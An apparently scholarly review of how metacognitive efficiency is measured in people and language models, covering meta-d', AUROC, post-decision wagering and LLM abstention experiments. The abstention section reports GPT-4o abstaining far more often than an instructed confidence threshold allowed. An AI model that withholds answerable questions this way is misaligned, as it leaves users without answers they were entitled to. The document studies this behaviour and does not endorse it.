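Servajean and Servajean tested language models with an experiment close to the psychologists' one. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to choose between two answers and state their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The models had to say whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, enough to avoid the shortage of trials that is a problem in human studies.

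| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
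| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, so the confidence ratings never separated right from wrong answers as well as each model's accuracy would allow. DeepSeek's AUROC falls from a good 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57, barely better than chance, on the deleted word. Its M-ratio hardly changes, so most of the drop in AUROC comes from the task being harder for it. The two measures can also produce opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

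Servajean and Servajean are right that d′ contributes to the gap between the measures, but the models' limited use of the rating scale probably does too. GPT-5's meta-d′ on speech and writing was 2.00, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.80 for the ideal observer in the dot task, but its actual AUROC was 0.73. The models used the full range of ratings only in the sentiment task. Using few ratings leaves few points on the ROC curve, which usually makes the measured area too small. M-ratio fills in the missing parts of the curve by assuming normal distributions, which is an advantage if the assumption holds but creates false precision if it doesn't.

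The human findings give two more reasons to treat these values with care. First, the sentences surely varied in difficulty, which would inflate M-ratio, and nobody knows whether they varied equally in all three tasks. Second, Mistral's M-ratio was 0.90 on sentiment and 0.69 on the deleted word, but its d′ also differed greatly between the two tasks, and in Guggenmos's simulations a d′ as low as 1.24 could by itself lower M-ratio. Comparing models with similar d′ on the same task, as in the sentiment comparison, avoids most of these problems.

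A second experiment tested whether models change their criterion for the answer itself when the prompt says that one answer carries a high risk. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's criterion was close to neutral (−0.03) when the prompt didn't mention risk. It moved to −1.43 when one answer was described as risky and to 0.77 when the other was, so GPT-5 needed more evidence before giving the risky answer. The effect was much weaker in some other cases, such as DeepSeek on sentiment, where the criterion only moved from 0.14 to 0.31. Sensitivity (d′) mostly changed little, as expected if only caution changed, although GPT-5's differed by up to 41% between prompts. How often a model gives an answer can therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt calls it risky, even when the model's ability to distinguish the cases stays the same.

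### The scale as part of the measurement

How a researcher asks for confidence also affects the results. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating on three benchmarks: multiple-choice knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and members of the LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 families. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

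They then varied the confidence scale. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The gains ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B (0.71 to 0.79). On a scale from 60 to 100, the six main models had much lower M-ratios, between 0.43 and 0.69, because they kept clustering their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

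These numbers aren't M-ratios in Maniscalco and Lau's sense, however. Dai and Wang define both d′ and meta-d′ as the difference between the z-scored rates at which correct and wrong answers exceed a confidence cut-off. The two quantities differ only in where the cut-off lies, so their ratio can't show how much of the evidence behind a choice also informed the confidence rating. The z-score difference also changes with the criterion, rising from 1.12 to 1.50 in the dot example with no change in the evidence. Switching to the 0–20 scale raised the models' meta-d′ by only 0.03 to 0.12. To count as confident, a rating must be above 90 on the original scale but 19 or 20 on the new one, so the switch could easily move answers across the cut-off.

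The study is still useful because its evidence that models favour a few round numbers doesn't depend on meta-d′, and calibration error was also lower on the 0–20 scale. But the claim that the shorter scale improves metacognitive efficiency needs testing with the standard fit on two-choice questions, or at least a comparison of AUROC between scales.

### What is the type-1 evidence for a free-text answer?

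In the dot task, d′ measures how well the observer tells left from right, and meta-d′ measures how well the observer's confidence ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. A question about Australia's capital has countless possible answers with no single axis between them, so answering it doesn't involve telling one stimulus, S1, from another, S2. A researcher can relabel the trials so that "correct" and "wrong" replace the two stimuli, but telling correct from wrong is the type-2 task, so d′ and meta-d′ then measure the same thing.

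Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran into this problem and changed methods. The study put 8,000 factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at seven temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in the choice of tokens), producing 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The first version of the paper reported M-ratios, but the current version, from July 2026, rejects them because the way they were constructed kept them near 1. Any differences between models closely followed the inequality of variance in their confidence signals, with a rank correlation of 0.95. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites the earlier analysis as showing that a model's efficiency varies between subject areas, and that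 variation still appears under the new measure.

The replacement comes from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that disappears once we know the confidence:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

where H is the entropy of correctness and I is its mutual information with confidence. A value of 0 means that confidence reveals nothing about correctness, and 1 means that it reveals everything. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into eight bins and subtracted the value that shuffled data produced, because small samples exaggerate mutual information.

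| Model (TriviaQA, temperature 1) | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 48% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

Confidence was about twice as informative in the best model as in the worst, and science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. The measure also predicted which models would gain the most accuracy from withholding the half of their answers with the lowest confidence. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose by 26 points for the Llama base model and 17 for Gemma. The models' ranking on the measure exactly matched their ranking by gain, but with only four models this would happen by chance one time in 24.

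The second version of the paper, which already used this measure, reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. This turned out to be mostly a grading error, because the automatic grader had marked many correct answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence. Mistral was the most verbose of the four models, and correcting the error raised its accuracy from 43% to 56% and moved its confidence from most informative to third. Any type-2 measure is vulnerable to such errors, since confidence in correct answers looks misplaced when the answer key is wrong, and a model that is misgraded more often than others seems to lack insight. Cacioli says some uneven grading error remains.

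The new measure still depends on how hard the task is and how cautious the observer is, two influences M-ratio was meant to remove. If an ideal observer says "sure" whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from the midpoint, the rating removes 13% of the uncertainty when d′ is 2 but only 4% when d′ is 1, although the observer uses all the evidence in both cases. If the observer with a d′ of 2 says "sure" only beyond 2 units, the 13% falls to 6%. Cacioli mostly avoids this effect of caution by using a continuous signal and bins of equal size, but it would return if a model's stated confidence were nearly always 95 or 100. In this study, the measure ranked the models exactly as AUROC did on both datasets. For free text, researchers can therefore still use AUROC to compare signals without penalising caution, but they can't yet tell how much of a low score comes from hard questions.

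### When the confidence signal also made the choice

Suppose a model labels a sentence by assigning probabilities to "positive" and "negative" and choosing the more probable label. The log of the ratio of these probabilities works like x in the dot task. Its sign determines the answer, and its distance from zero determines the token-probability confidence. The model is an ideal observer by construction, so its M-ratio will be 1 unless the log ratios depart from equal-variance bell curves. In a person, an M-ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings had made full use of the evidence, but here it only reflects the researcher's use of the same number for both the answer and the confidence.

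M-ratio makes more sense for stated confidence, which could fail to reflect the evidence behind the choice. Psychologists can't see that evidence in people, so they use meta-d′ to estimate how good a person's ratings could have been. In this simple labelling task, researchers can see the evidence, because it is the model's label probabilities. They can therefore compare how well the label probabilities and the stated confidence rank the same answers, without assuming bell curves. The comparison has to use the prompt that produced the answer, since Kim and Kang showed how much token probabilities depend on it. It is also less clear for a model like GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, because the final label may only record a decision already made during the reasoning.

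Random sampling can also raise AUROC without any change in the model's knowledge or self-monitoring. Imagine a model that always gives one label a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and whose favoured label is correct 70% of the time. If it always picks the favoured label, its accuracy is 70%, its confidence never varies, and its AUROC is 0.5. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, its accuracy drops to 58%, but the AUROC of its token probability rises to 0.67, because some of its errors now come from picking the label with a probability of 0.3. This may partly explain why, in Cacioli's study, higher temperatures lowered accuracy in all four models but left confidence about as informative as before in three of them, and made it markedly more informative in the Llama base model.

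## When a bet and a confidence rating disagree, which should be believed?

Meta-d′ deals with caution in the analysis, but Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tried to remove it during the experiment by having people bet on their own answers. In 2007 they argued that anyone who knows an answer is right will want to profit from it, so a person who keeps placing small bets on right answers doesn't know they're right. They presented these bets as an objective measure of awareness, free of the uncertainties of verbal reports and confidence ratings.

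Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring bets. People have little motive to report exactly how confident they feel, and money gives them one. People also differ in how they understand words like "aware" and "confident", but to bet they only need to understand the rules.

### Right answers and small bets

In one of Persaud, McLeod and Cowey's three tasks, described in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, the blindsight patient GY judged whether a faint striped pattern was present in his blind field. He was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, but bet high on only 48% of his right answers. When he was aware of a stimulus, he bet high.

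In the artificial grammar task, people classified 81% of new letter strings correctly. They bet high on 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones, so when they bet low, they were still right about 78% of the time. The stakes were £1 or £2, so each low bet cost them about 55p in expected winnings.

The third task was the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. Players bet on each card before turning it over. They came to draw mostly from the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from those decks before betting aggressively. This delay disappeared when the experimenters stopped every ten cards to ask what the players knew about the game. Persaud takes this as a sign that questions can change the awareness they are supposed to measure, which would be another reason to prefer bets.

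### What a small bet can mean

Most people dislike losing £1 more than they like winning £1, a tendency that economists call loss aversion. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, s the stake, and L the weight a person puts on losses relative to gains. The bet is then worth

$$s\,[\,p-L(1-p)\,].$$

The larger stake is better whenever the part in brackets is positive, which means whenever p exceeds L/(1+L). With an L of 1, that is 0.5. With an L of 2, it is two thirds. Someone with an L of 2 who is 60% sure values a £1 bet at −20p and a £2 bet at −40p. She'll choose the £1 bet, although she is well aware that she is more likely to be right than wrong. (Researchers who tell a language model that wrong answers cost points have to allow for a similar calculation.)

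A low bet shows that someone thinks they are guessing only if their L is 1. Such a person could always bet high, because the larger bet is better if they have any confidence at all and no worse if they have none. Almost nobody does this. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) cites a study by Schurger and Sher in which only 2 of more than 100 people always bet high, even though they were encouraged to bet high.

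Colin Clifford and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to GY and showed that a detection model could reproduce his behaviour using the same sensory evidence for the answer and the bet. The dot model from the previous section gives a simple version, in which an ideal observer is right 70% of the time, as GY was, and only the weight on losses varies.

| Weight on losses (L) | Confidence needed to bet high | High bets on right answers | High bets on wrong answers |
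|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 39% |
| 2.74 | 73% | 47% | 23% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 11% |

The 2.74 is the average weight that Fleming and Dolan (2010) estimated in their own betting experiment, reported in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. An observer with that weight who makes full use of the evidence bets high on 47% of right answers, almost exactly GY's figure. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows GY's own weight and Fleming and Dolan's model is more complicated than this one. But it means that 48% can't count as evidence that he was unaware. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey treated 48% as no better than chance, but this number has no chance level, because someone who knows nothing could bet high every time or never. The relevant test is whether they bet high more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

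Persaud replies that if GY used the same information for his answers and his bets, he made good use of it only in his answers, which is difficult to explain unless he lacked awareness. Loss aversion explains this quite easily, because he could lose money only by betting.

The bets in the other two tasks are harder to explain by caution alone. A person who knew that their grammar answers were right 78% of the time would need an L of about 3.4, well above the average, to bet low on them. So the participants probably did underestimate how much they had learned. For the Iowa task, *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* reports an attempt to predict people's bets from a separate measure of each person's risk aversion. Risk aversion accounted for only part of the delay. The separate measure was also uncorrelated with the risk aversion people showed in the task itself, so measuring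 a person's caution elsewhere isn't enough to correct for its effect on their bets.

### Raising the stakes

Fleming and Dolan tested the objection by changing the stakes while keeping the stimuli the same. Thirteen people saw a heavily masked string of four letters, decided whether it was a word, and bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. The strings appeared for one of three durations, and each person did 1,440 trials on each of two days.

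As the high bet grew, people bet high on fewer of their right answers, even when the strings were easiest to see. Their ability to tell words from non-words (d′) didn't depend on the stakes. Most of the change was a shift in their criterion for betting high. By Persaud's measure, the same person would therefore have seemed less aware of the same letters with £10 at stake than with £1.

The formula above doesn't predict this, because the size of the stake cancels out when we ask whether the larger bet is better. Fleming and Dolan's model also assumes that the felt value of money grows more slowly than the sum itself, and more slowly for gains than for losses. For example, if winning £V feels like $V^{0.8}$ and losing it feels like $2V^{0.9}$, a person needs to be 69% sure to choose £1 over 50p, and 72% sure to choose £10 over 50p.

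For the briefest strings, people's bets also became worse at separating right from wrong answers. Type-2 d′ (the difference in z-scores from the previous section) fell from 0.91 with a £1 bet to 0.50 with a £10 bet. The shift in criterion can't have caused this fall, because a stricter criterion would slightly raise type-2 d′, as it did in the dot example. Fleming and Dolan also point out that the share of misjudged bets (high bets on wrong answers and low bets on right ones) rose from 34% to 45% across all durations. This is much weaker evidence, because betting high less often is enough to raise the share. In the table above, raising L from 1 to 2.74 increases it from 30% to 44% with no loss of information. It isn't clear why large stakes would impair people's judgement of their answers. Worrying about the money could distract them, but that would probably make them worse at recognising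 words too.

### What a bet is about

In *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008), Anil Seth argued that bets wouldn't measure awareness directly even if researchers could control for loss aversion. When someone bets, they act on a judgement about how reliable their answer is. That judgement is different from the experience of seeing, and it can be wrong or biased in its own ways. Seth doesn't think any other behavioural measure gives direct access to experience either, so his objection doesn't favour ratings over bets.

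According to Scientific American, GY denied any visual experience in his blind field, yet he bet high on 48% of his right answers there. If he had bet only on the basis of what he saw, he would have bet low every time. He may have trusted some of his guesses more than others, or he may have bet high now and then, since he would lose nothing on average by betting on a pure guess.

Bets can also rise when confidence doesn't. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014) ran three experiments with a simulated roulette wheel, each with different students. The students predicted red or black 90 times. In two experiments, they rated their confidence in each prediction on a nine-point scale, and in the other they bet between 10p and 90p on it. Each additional loss in a row raised the odds of an above-average bet by about a third. The length of a losing streak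 had no reliable effect on confidence, although people were less confident after a loss than after a win.

Studer and colleagues interpret the larger bets as an attempt to win back lost money, because confidence should have risen too if people had come to believe that a win was due. No one can predict a roulette wheel, so these experiments can't show whether bets or ratings follow accuracy more closely. The researchers also excluded between 22% and 30% of the students in each experiment because they always chose the same colour or gave the same response. The results do show that a bet isn't just a cautious version of a confidence rating. Bets are too small when people are averse to losses and too big when they chase them, so no fixed correction will turn a bet into a confidence rating.

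### Gambles without losses

*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) dealt with loss aversion by using bets in which students could win a sweet but not lose one. After classifying a letter string, each student shuffled two cards, one of them a winner, and picked one face down. The student then bet on either the classification or the card. If a sweet is worth v to a student who thinks their answer has probability p of being right, betting on the answer is worth pv and betting on the card is worth 0.5v. The v cancels, so the answer is the better bet whenever p is above 0.5, however much the student hates losing. The method also defines guessing without relying on the word, because anyone who prefers the card is treating their answer as no better than a coin flip.

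Dienes and Seth compared this with ordinary bets of one or two sweets and with a choice between "guess" and "sure", using a separate group of students for each method.

| Method | Students | Low-confidence responses | Extra accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 40 | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Say "guess" or "sure" | 30 | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Bet on the answer or a card | 30 | 28% | 17 points |

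Ordinary bets were no better than words at separating right from wrong answers. The difference in the last column was too small to show that bets were worse, but the confidence interval ruled out an advantage of more than 2 points. Dienes and Seth also tested most of the students for risk aversion by asking how much they would pay for lottery tickets. The more risk-averse the bettors were, the less their bets reflected their accuracy (a correlation of 0.52). The card method showed no such relationship, and "guess" or "sure" showed no significant one, though only 20 of the students who used those words took the test.

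When students preferred the card, 58% of their classifications were still right. So even with this corrected measure, there is evidence that people have knowledge they don't know they have, at least in artificial grammar learning. Ordinary bets would suggest more of this knowledge, since students made the low bet on 63% of trials but chose the card on only 28%.

The card method only shows whether confidence is above 50%. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2014) tested matching probabilities, a version that gives a number. The person states the lowest chance of winning at which they would take a lottery over a bet on their own answer. The computer draws a random number. If it is below the stated chance, the person wins a prize if their answer is right. If it is above, they play a lottery for the same prize, with the drawn number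 as their chance of winning.

You have the best chance of winning the prize if you report your true confidence. Suppose you think your answer is 70% likely to be right. If you say 60% and the computer draws 65%, you trade a 70% chance of winning for a 65% one. If you say 80% and it draws 75%, you keep your 70% chance and miss the 75% one. Because there is only one prize, your attitude to risk doesn't affect this.

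Massoni and colleagues tested 113 students, who judged which of two circles contained more dots. One group reported confidence using matching probabilities, another gave simple ratings from 0 to 100, and the third used a refined form of betting called the quadratic scoring rule. The betting group chose from a menu of payments. The riskiest option, which corresponds to 100% confidence, paid 10 cents for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The safest, which corresponds to 50%, paid 7.5 cents either way. Students chose the safest option 25.5% of the time and the riskiest 39.8% of the time, far above the 18% that detection theory predicted for the riskiest option from their accuracy. Risk aversion can explain why they chose the safest option more often than predicted, but not why they did the same with the riskiest.

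Matching probabilities produced the distribution of confidence closest to the prediction. Massoni and colleagues conclude that this is the best of the three methods for studies based on detection theory. They have a good case against the betting menu but a weaker one against simple ratings. The rating scale was initially set to 75%, and many students left it there. The instructions also let students use any numbers they liked as long as higher ones meant more confidence, so we shouldn't expect their ratings to behave like probabilities. Matching probabilities had no advantage in discrimination. Their average AUROC was 0.07 below the ideal observer's, compared with 0.06 below for each of the other methods.

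### Bets, ratings and the clarity of an image

Visibility reports predicted right answers best in the comparison by Sandberg and colleagues discussed earlier. They showed 36 people one of four shapes for between 16 and 192 milliseconds. One group of 12 rated how clearly they had seen the shape, another rated their confidence, and the third placed imaginary bets of €5 to €20. One step up the visibility scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by 6.3, compared with 3.8 for confidence and 3.9 for bets. On this measure, bets were no worse than confidence ratings.

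Bets came last on the other test, which measured how often people were right when they gave the lowest response. Guessing among the four shapes would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy was 27.9% for "no experience", 36.6% for "not confident at all" and 42.0% for the €5 bet. Sandberg and colleagues infer that the visibility scale detects conscious knowledge most completely and bets detect it least completely.

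I don't think that is a fair test of bets.

If the bets paid even money, as in Persaud's version, betting on an answer that is 42% likely to be right would lose money on average. A sensible bettor with no loss aversion would choose €5 for any confidence between 25% and 50%, despite knowing that they would be right more often than chance on those trials. The visibility scale avoids this problem because its lowest step means that the person saw nothing. Its advantage over confidence ratings may arise because people have a vague impression of a shape before they are willing to express any confidence in naming it.

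### When money changes the confidence

Matching probabilities give people no reason to misreport their confidence, but the money at stake may still change how confident they are. Maël Lebreton and colleagues paid people for accurate confidence in a perceptual task and varied how much they stood to gain or lose (University of Amsterdam, *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements*, 2018). The incentives improved some aspects of confidence accuracy but also introduced a bias. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) summarises this bias as higher confidence when people could gain money and lower confidence when they could lose it, even when the judgements were similarly difficult.

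*Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* describes four perceptual experiments in which incentives consistently biased people's probability reports. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a smaller bias when people weren't judging a choice of their own. So a rating collected with money at stake isn't a neutral standard for checking a bet. Keeping the prize the same on every trial would at least stop the bias from varying between conditions.

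### Choosing between them

A confidence rating is the better default for finding out whether people know when they are right. Bets didn't beat ratings in any of these comparisons, and they vary with the stakes, recent losses and the bettor's dislike of risk. The card method is preferable when a sceptic might doubt that people who say they are guessing really are. Matching probabilities have the best theoretical support for measuring confidence as a probability, although nobody has yet shown that they beat a rating scale with clear instructions and no starting value. The visibility scale is the natural choice for measuring how clearly someone saw something, because it is the only one of these measures on which people rate that.

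Bets are still useful with participants who can't explain how sure they are. Persaud describes a study in which three-year-olds bet heavily on wrong predictions about where a character in a story would go, while their eyes moved to the right place. A bet is also the best evidence of what a person will risk, which may be what a researcher wants to know.

The stake formula can also help explain a single disagreement. If someone rates an answer at 60% and bets low, the two responses are compatible as long as their L is above 1.5, as it was for everyone in Fleming and Dolan's experiment. If they rate it at 90% and still bet low, their L would have to be above 9, about twice the highest value in that experiment. Loss aversion is then an unlikely explanation, so the researcher should check whether the person understood the bet and meant the 90%.

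## Do language models act on the confidence they state?

Loss aversion can stop people from betting much on answers they believe are right. A language model has no money to lose, but a prompt can let it withhold answers. Researchers can then check whether it withholds the ones it was least confident about.

### Withholding the less confident answers

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain when they have the option.

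In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The team rescaled the token-probability confidence in each answer to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In a second prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and told the model it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in Phase 1.

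GPT-4o's token-probability confidence in Phase 1 predicted which questions it would decline to answer in Phase 2. When that confidence was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers also tested whether abstention depended on how hard the question was, how closely it matched text on Wikipedia, or its topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

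Still, GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very efficiently. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746. (The main text gives 0.90, but 0.746 is the figure for these 1,000 questions, and a later run by Kumaran gave 0.742.) If the confidence values follow bell curves, answering the same number of questions, but only those with the highest token probability, would have given an accuracy of about 82%, compared with 69.1%.

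Stated confidence also predicted abstention, even though it was worse at separating right from wrong answers. The last two columns below show how much each signal improved the prediction of abstention when the other was already in the statistical model. The improvement is given in pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means the statistical model predicts no better than the overall abstention rate alone.

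| Model | AUROC for correctness, token probability | AUROC for correctness, stated | Correlation of the two | Gain from adding stated | Gain from adding token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

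In Gemma, stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it added twice as much to the prediction of abstention as token probability did. A user who wants to predict whether Gemma will abstain should therefore look at both signals. The fact that each signal improves on the other's prediction doesn't by itself show that the model has two kinds of confidence, because combining two noisy measures of a single quantity would also improve the prediction.

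The two confidence signals didn't capture everything that affected the decision. Kumaran's team recorded Gemma's activations just before its Phase 1 answer, when abstaining wasn't yet an option. After accounting for both signals, these activations still predicted whether Gemma would later abstain (AUROC 0.77). The extra information didn't seem to be about whether the answer was correct. When the team trained a probe to predict correctness from the same activations, its output didn't improve the prediction of abstention (AUROC 0.51).

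### Changing the activations and the instructions

To test whether the link between confidence and abstention is causal, the researchers used steering in Phase 3, adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured its best answer over abstaining and 25 on which this preference was much weaker. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's to get a "high-confidence" direction, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one.

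They then added one or the other while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if high-confidence steering made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

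The effect is very large, but it is less clear what the researchers were steering. They had sorted the questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the resulting direction could partly represent "choose option 5" instead of "I'm unsure of the facts". Their follow-up analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering. This doesn't resolve the question, because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a change from abstaining to answering is itself a large enough shift of this kind.

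A later experiment by Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoids much of the problem. He derived a stated-confidence direction for Gemma 4 31B from activations recorded before the model had seen any option to abstain, and removed the part it shared with token-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence made it abstain only slightly less often, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. This is better evidence that something connected with stated confidence influences the decision, though not necessarily the stated number itself, since the model can abstain without producing one.

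In Phase 4 of the earlier study, the prompt gave the models a confidence threshold, T. It told them to rate their confidence privately, answer if it was above T%, and otherwise ask an "oracle" for help. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All four models abstained more often as T rose, and their Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they abstained on.

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in Phase 2 | Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
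|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly, using its token-probability confidence, would have 80% in the last column. DeepSeek came close. GPT-4o was far too cautious. It would abstain more often than not at 80% confidence, even when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 50%.

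Gemma's figure comes from a prompt selected for making it abstain. With the prompt that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This is a sensible way to study how abstention works once it happens, but it doesn't show how reliably Gemma follows instructions about when to abstain.

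### Commitment or correctness?

Kumaran's follow-up, a preprint from June 2026, examines whether stated confidence is about correctness at all. It isn't an independent check, because he also led the earlier study. This time the models only chose whether to commit to their earlier answer or abstain, without answering the question again. Four of them answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B.

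Kumaran scored each confidence signal on two outcomes for the same answers and called the difference the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later stood by had higher confidence than one it later withheld. The second is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. A gap above zero means the signal predicts whether the model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

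Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and response format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. For example, a signal with an AUROC of 0.56 for correctness would have one of 0.72 for abstention. For token-probability confidence in the four models above, the average gap was +0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

When Kumaran removed the prompt's warning to be careful, stated confidence still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, in nearly every combination. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%.

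Kumaran points out that a positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%. Its ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict correctness. He therefore tried to remove the information about correctness from stated confidence and see what was left.

### What the residual can show

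Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from stated confidence. The residual is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for predicting abstention but 0.49 for predicting correctness.

Kumaran compares two explanations. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that an answer is right, and the model abstains when this reading is too low. In the second, stated confidence also reflects a separate inclination to commit to an answer, unrelated to correctness. He says that under the first explanation the residual would be pure noise and predict neither outcome, so he takes the result as support for the second.

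This inference fails if the noise enters before both the report and the decision. Suppose stated confidence is e + n, where e is the evidence and n is the noise, and the model abstains whenever e + n is below a threshold. Subtracting e from stated confidence leaves n, which is unrelated to correctness but still predicts abstention, because a low n both lowers the stated confidence and makes the model more likely to abstain.

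We can calculate how well it would predict abstention. If e and n are independent and follow bell curves, the model withholds half its answers, and noise makes up a share q of the variance of e + n, then the residual's AUROC for abstention is

$$\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{q}{2}}.$$

With equal amounts of evidence and noise, q is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.83. When q is 0.1, the AUROC is 0.64, the same as Kumaran's median. In both cases the AUROC for correctness is 0.5, so the first explanation predicts the pattern he found. His two explanations are mathematically the same model, with the extra term called "noise" in one and "inclination to commit" in the other.

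His prediction does hold for noise that enters only when the model reports its confidence, such as an arbitrary choice between "Likely" and "Very good chance". Such noise would affect the stated label but not the decision, so the residual would predict neither outcome. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that stated confidence is just token-probability confidence plus random error in the wording. It doesn't show whether the model is inclined to commit for reasons unrelated to correctness or is acting on a poor estimate of correctness. In the second case, a model that overrates its knowledge of engineering prizes would state high confidence in its answers about them and stand by those answers, whether or not they were right.

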